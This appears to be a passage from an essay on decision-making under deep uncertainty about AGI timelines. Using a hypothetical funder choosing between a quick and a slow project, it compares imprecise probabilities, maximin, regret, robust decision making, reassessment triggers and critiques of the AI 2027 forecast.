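The funder could keep both numbers and use a range from 20% to 41%. This is an imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a range or set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together represent one person's beliefs.

A person with an imprecise probability thinks the evidence doesn't justify choosing 30.5% over 25% or 35% for AGI by the end of 2030. This is different from having a broad forecast, since someone can spread their probability over fifty years and still give exactly 30.5% to AGI by that date.

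The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which many people seem to reason this way. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities explains both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know. A funder might likewise prefer the quick project because its yield doesn't depend on the disputed probability.

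The case for imprecision about AGI is that forecasters often have to guess a number without a good reason for choosing it over its neighbours. Someone building a model might wonder whether a median should be 40 or 50, find some reasons for each, and be unable to tell which are stronger. Nobody has had feedback about AGI that would show how far to trust such hunches. A forecaster may still have good reason to think 2060 is too late for a median, so an imprecise forecast can rule out a lot.

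Defenders of precise forecasts reply that people have learned to predict increasingly unfamiliar events with some success, and that a precise probability is a best guess, not a claim to know the exact answer. One contributor to *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would rather give one probability and note how easily it might change. The funder could give 30% and warn that another week of reading might well move it to 20% or 40%.

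A range doesn't determine a choice until the funder adopts a rule for using it. Over the range from 20% to 41%, the slow project's expected value varies from 11.2 down to 8.26, while the quick project's is always 10. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the best-known rules, and four of them lead to these choices:

| Rule | What the funder may choose | Result |
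|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The option with the highest worst expected value | Quick (10 against 8.26) |
| Maximax | The option with the highest best expected value | Slow (11.2 against 10) |
| Maximality | Any option that no other single option beats throughout the range | Either |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best at some probability in the range | Either |

Maximality and E-admissibility can disagree when there are more than two options. Suppose a compromise project yields 4.9 units if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 11.9 if it doesn't. It beats the quick project when the probability of AGI by then is 20%, and the slow one when it is 41%, so maximality permits it. But at every probability in the range, either the quick project or the slow one is better, so E-admissibility rules it out.

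The funder can be permitted to choose either project without finding them equally good. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But if the slow project's yield rose from 14 to 14.5, its expected value would range from 8.56 to 11.6, and the funder would still be undecided.

The forecasts still matter to someone who uses a range of probabilities, because they set its lowest and highest values. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if another is better at every probability in the set. For example, if Ana and Ben ignored the model based on past inventions, the range would run from 30% to 45%, and all three rules would require choosing the quick project.

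The ends of the range can also have too much influence. If the slow project yielded 30 units, Ana and Ben would both prefer it, but adding a third forecast of 80% to the range would make the quick one the maximin choice. Anyone who uses maximin must therefore judge very carefully which forecasts are credible enough to include.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people never have imprecise probabilities, because no good rule connects such probabilities to choices. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other to a person who knows in advance that both are coming and learns nothing relevant in between.

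With the funder's range, the bets could be as follows. Bet A gains 7 units if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and loses 13 if it has. Bet B loses 5 units if AGI hasn't arrived by then and gains 15 if it has. Anyone who takes both gains 2 units whatever happens.

On its own, Bet A is worth 3 units at 20% and −1.2 at 41%, while Bet B is worth −1 at 20% and 3.2 at 41%. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the funder may therefore refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B, even though taking both would guarantee 2 units. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking below 35% and Bet B above 25%, so at least one is worth taking at any probability. Ana would take Bet B and Ben would take Bet A.

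Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. The funder could use the midpoint of the range, 30.5%, which is also the plain average. But then the funder would act exactly like someone who assigned a precise probability of 30.5%. If the evidence is too thin to justify that number, it is odd for the evidence to justify every decision the number implies.

Another suggestion is that refusing Bet A should narrow the funder's range, so that they later accept Bet B. Elga objects that people's choices aren't evidence about what they are betting on, just as putting on a raincoat shouldn't make anyone more confident that it will rain. A funder could instead plan to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. But once they have refused Bet A, Bet B has the same possible results as it would if nobody had ever offered Bet A. Elga therefore doesn't see why a person who cares only about those results should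 have to accept Bet B in one case and not in the other.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that people should think ahead when they choose. Suppose the funder uses maximin and knows they will still use it when Bet B comes. If they take Bet A, they will then take Bet B as well, because both bets together guarantee 2 units, while Bet A alone could be worth −1.2 on average. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and get nothing, so they should take Bet A and then Bet B. Chandler proves that, in general, people who use maximin this way won't refuse both bets, provided they have accurate beliefs about their own future choices. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga lists his earlier remark about a rule of this kind as one of the original paper's errors.

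Chandler also proves that maximality and E-admissibility sometimes permit both refusals even for someone who thinks ahead. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend imprecise probabilities more broadly, arguing that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Grilo (2026), however, strongly agreed with Elga's paper when he shared it on a forum that July.

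Elga's objection concerns sequences of choices, so it matters little for a funder who chooses once between two projects and more for a foundation that makes hundreds of grants. Under a permissive rule, each grant could be defensible by itself while the whole set is worse than another set the foundation could have chosen, no matter when AGI arrives. Maximin avoids this problem, but Chandler notes Teddy Seidenfeld's criticism that it can make people treat free information as harmful.

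### Regret and dividing the effort

The funder could also ignore the probabilities and look only at how badly each choice could turn out. One measure of this is regret, the gap between what an option yields in a given outcome and what the best option for that outcome would have yielded.

| | AGI by the end of 2030 | No AGI by then | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project: yield | 10 | 10 | |
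| Quick project: regret | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Slow project: yield | 0 | 14 | |
| Slow project: regret | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A funder who wants to keep the largest possible regret small should choose the quick project, which can fall only 4 units short. But they can do better if they can divide their money. Let s be the share they spend on the slow project, and suppose each project yields results in proportion to its share. If AGI arrives by the end of 2030, the regret is 10s. If it doesn't, the regret is 4 × (1 − s). Raising s increases one and reduces the other, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

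10s = 4 × (1 − s), which gives s = 2/7

With two-sevenths of the money on the slow project, the funder gets 7.1 units if AGI arrives and 11.1 if it doesn't. Either way, the regret is just under 2.9. (The share equals the switching probability because both come from the same payoffs, 4/(4 + 10).)

This method would recommend the same division even if everyone agreed that AGI had a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, which would be a waste of money. The funder can fix this by using the forecasts as limits on the probability. If Ana is right, moving a share s of the money to the slow project loses 1.74s units on average. If Ben is right, leaving the rest in the quick project loses 1.2 × (1 − s) on average. These losses are equal, at about 0.71 units, when s is about 41%. Putting all the money in one project could lose an average of 1.2 units if it is the quick one, or 1.74 if it is the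 slow one.

This kind of hedging assumes that half a project is worth half as much as a whole one, which is often false; half a book, for example, is worth very little. If half the money produced only a quarter of each project's results, an even split would yield 2.5 units if AGI arrived and 6 if it didn't. The funder would do better in both cases by putting everything into the quick project.

Regret can also depend on options that nobody would take. Suppose someone offers the funder a third project that gains 25 units if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030 and loses 10 if it has. Its largest regret is 20, so the funder rejects it. But including it in the comparison raises the quick project's largest regret to 15 and the slow project's to 11, so the slow project now has the lowest figure. It is hard to see why rejecting a third project should change which of the other two is better.

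### Testing plans instead of predicting

Some planners don't start with a forecast. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) describes "deep uncertainty" as when people don't know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Robust decision making, a method for choosing in such situations, aims to improve decisions rather than predictions (Lempert, *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, 2025).

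The method developed partly from arguments about military models at RAND. In 1982, a British fleet spent about two months sailing to the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had seized. Sceptics of combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight. The sceptics wondered how insight could be useful if it came from models whose predictions nobody could trust.

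*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends the method for planners who face a hard-to-predict future. Planners run a model thousands of times under different assumptions to find out when a plan would fail. This is useful even if no single run is a good prediction.

The funder would first list their aims, the available projects, what they are unsure about and how these are connected. They might decide that a plan fails if it falls more than 3 units short of the best available project. They don't know when AGI will arrive, or whether the slow project would yield 12 units or 17.

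A computer then calculates how each project performs in thousands of combinations of arrival dates and yields, and the funder looks for what the failures have in common. The slow project fails whenever AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and its exact yield hardly matters. The quick project fails when AGI arrives later and the slow project would have yielded more than 13.

The funder now knows what needs fixing and can look for a better plan. Suppose the slow project's manager could publish results worth 7 units within the first year, but doing so would reduce the final total from 14 units to 13. This staged version would yield 7 units if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and 13 if it doesn't. It passes both tests because it falls only 3 units short of the better original project if AGI arrives by then, and 1 unit short if it doesn't. Ana expects 10.54 units from it and Ben expects 11.8, so each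 prefers it to both original projects, and they can agree to fund it even though they still disagree about the probability.

Planners then test the new plan too. The staged project fails if AGI arrives before the first results are out, and Ana and Ben would both still choose it if they thought the chance of that was below 7%. So they still need a forecast, but only for a single year, and only to tell whether that chance is above or below 7%.

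The staged version is also best only for someone who puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 between 12.5% and 50%. Someone with a higher estimate should take the quick project, and someone with a lower one should take the original slow project. Robust decision making helped Ana and Ben because it produced a project that suited both of their forecasts.

This method can mislead planners because the results depend on which futures they choose to test. Suppose the funder tests every arrival year from 2027 to 2060 and counts how often each project succeeds. The slow project fails in 4 of the 34 years. A funder who treats this as a 12% risk is assuming that AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of those years, which nobody argued. If the tests stopped at 2036, the slow project would fail in 4 of 10 years and look much riskier. A contributor to the discussion *Model based policy analysis under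 deep uncertainty* acknowledges that choosing scenarios takes judgement and thinks that concentrating on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using exploratory modeling for AI policy, with thousands of scenarios instead of the one to three most likely ones. A strategy can also allow for many scenarios without simulating them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI progress takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They aren't trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. Their strategy would suit governments that can't agree on a date, but a government confident of AGI in 2028 might accept fewer long-term options in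 return for faster protection.

### Deciding in advance when to reconsider

A plan can also be robust because people change it as they learn more. Planners identify which assumptions, if wrong, would make the plan fail. They then choose signs to watch for and decide what to do if those signs appear. For the slow project, the main assumption is that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2030.

Ben can use his weights to decide what should make him reconsider. He would switch after two independent pieces of evidence that were each twice as likely under the trend model as under the others, but not after only one. For Ana, one result that was half as likely under the trend model as under the others would lower her forecast to 33%, and a second would lower it to about 25%. Each of them can therefore write down now that two such results in the other's favour should change their mind. A funder who backed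 Ben's choice would know what to watch for without deciding who was right.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set explicit triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise assumptions that depend on long timelines.

But they warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Experts find it hard to specify thresholds in advance and disagree about how important they are when AI crosses them. For example, if AI wrote nearly all of a company's code but people still chose most of the experiments, officials could argue for months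 about whether AI had automated more than half of the research. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

These two pieces of advice are compatible if the trigger starts a review instead of a response. Officials might hold the review and then do nothing, but they could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for a decision and preparing several possible responses beforehand.

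A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. If it takes a year to move from the slow project to the quick one, a sign that usually appears six months before AGI comes too late. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s, and want governments to follow several indicators in real time. A forecast helps by giving a rough estimate of how much warning each indicator would provide.

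They also match triggers to the kind of harm. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no company is selling it, so governments need to test models before release. For security measures like this, they advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared would do much more harm than building testing capacity too soon.

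They don't extend this advice to every policy, since preparing too early or too late does harm. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone would see who had failed to prepare. If it arrives in 2050, testing laboratories built and staff trained in the 2020s would still have been useful in the meantime.

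Large companies can afford to comply with premature rules more easily than start-ups can, and limits on openly shared models could leave a few companies with most of the power. Rules might even prevent people from using today's AI for defence. These harms build up slowly and fall on many people, so governments can easily overlook them. Governments can avoid some of these harms by choosing measures that are useful on many timelines. But a government considering a strict rule that would prevent a disaster in 2029 and do only harm if AGI were decades away would still have to estimate the chance of early AGI.

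### Whether to base a life decision on a weak model

Ordinary people face the same problem when they read a forecast such as *AI 2027* and wonder whether to change careers. The computational physicist titotal examined the code behind *AI 2027* and argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that they shouldn't rely on the forecast.

One of the main objections was to a curve that the forecasters gave about a 40% probability. It projected the length of the software tasks that AI could complete, assuming that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length in under four years, even if AI starts with tasks that take a nanosecond. The forecasters could reply that they used the curve only up to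 a certain length, but titotal found little evidence for choosing this curve over others.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* also plots six curves that arguably fit the same data, if you accept plausible reasons for ignoring some of the points. Their dates for the arrival of superhuman coding range from less than a year away to never. Titotal objected most to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". The post recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and warns against actions that could go very badly if the forecast is wrong.

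One reply was that inaction is also a bet, because people who stay in their jobs out of distrust for a forecast are relying on some other view of the future, usually an unstated one. Many decisions people made after reading *AI 2027*, such as saving less for retirement or leaving a degree to work on AI safety, would be unfortunate but not disastrous if AGI were decades away. The reply's second point was that robust plans may not always exist. A policy adviser who split their time between influencing the current government and building expertise for later might do both badly, like a funder who splits money between two projects that each need full funding.

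Defenders of titotal answered that a bad model can be worse than none, because its numbers make a weak argument look rigorous. They gave the example of an influential economics paper on government debt, which people had used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. People can also make good decisions from common sense or a careful explanation, without a numerical model. But unexamined common sense is no better than a model, and deciding what a robust plan should withstand still requires a rough idea of which futures are likely.

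The group behind *AI 2027* later found serious mistakes in the model and replaced it, so titotal was right that it was unreliable. But AI progress has been closer to the scenario's pace than to the pace most other forecasts predicted, so people who took its warning seriously were better prepared than those who dismissed it.

The two-project example suggests that titotal's advice and the reply are less opposed than they look. Someone who refuses to forecast and carries on with the slow project is acting as though the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 were below 28.6%. But someone who follows titotal's advice to avoid choices that could go very badly should take the quick project, because the slow one might yield nothing. Ana chose the quick project too, because she expects AGI early. A reader could therefore reject every number in *AI 2027* and still have good reason to prefer work that produces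 results soon.
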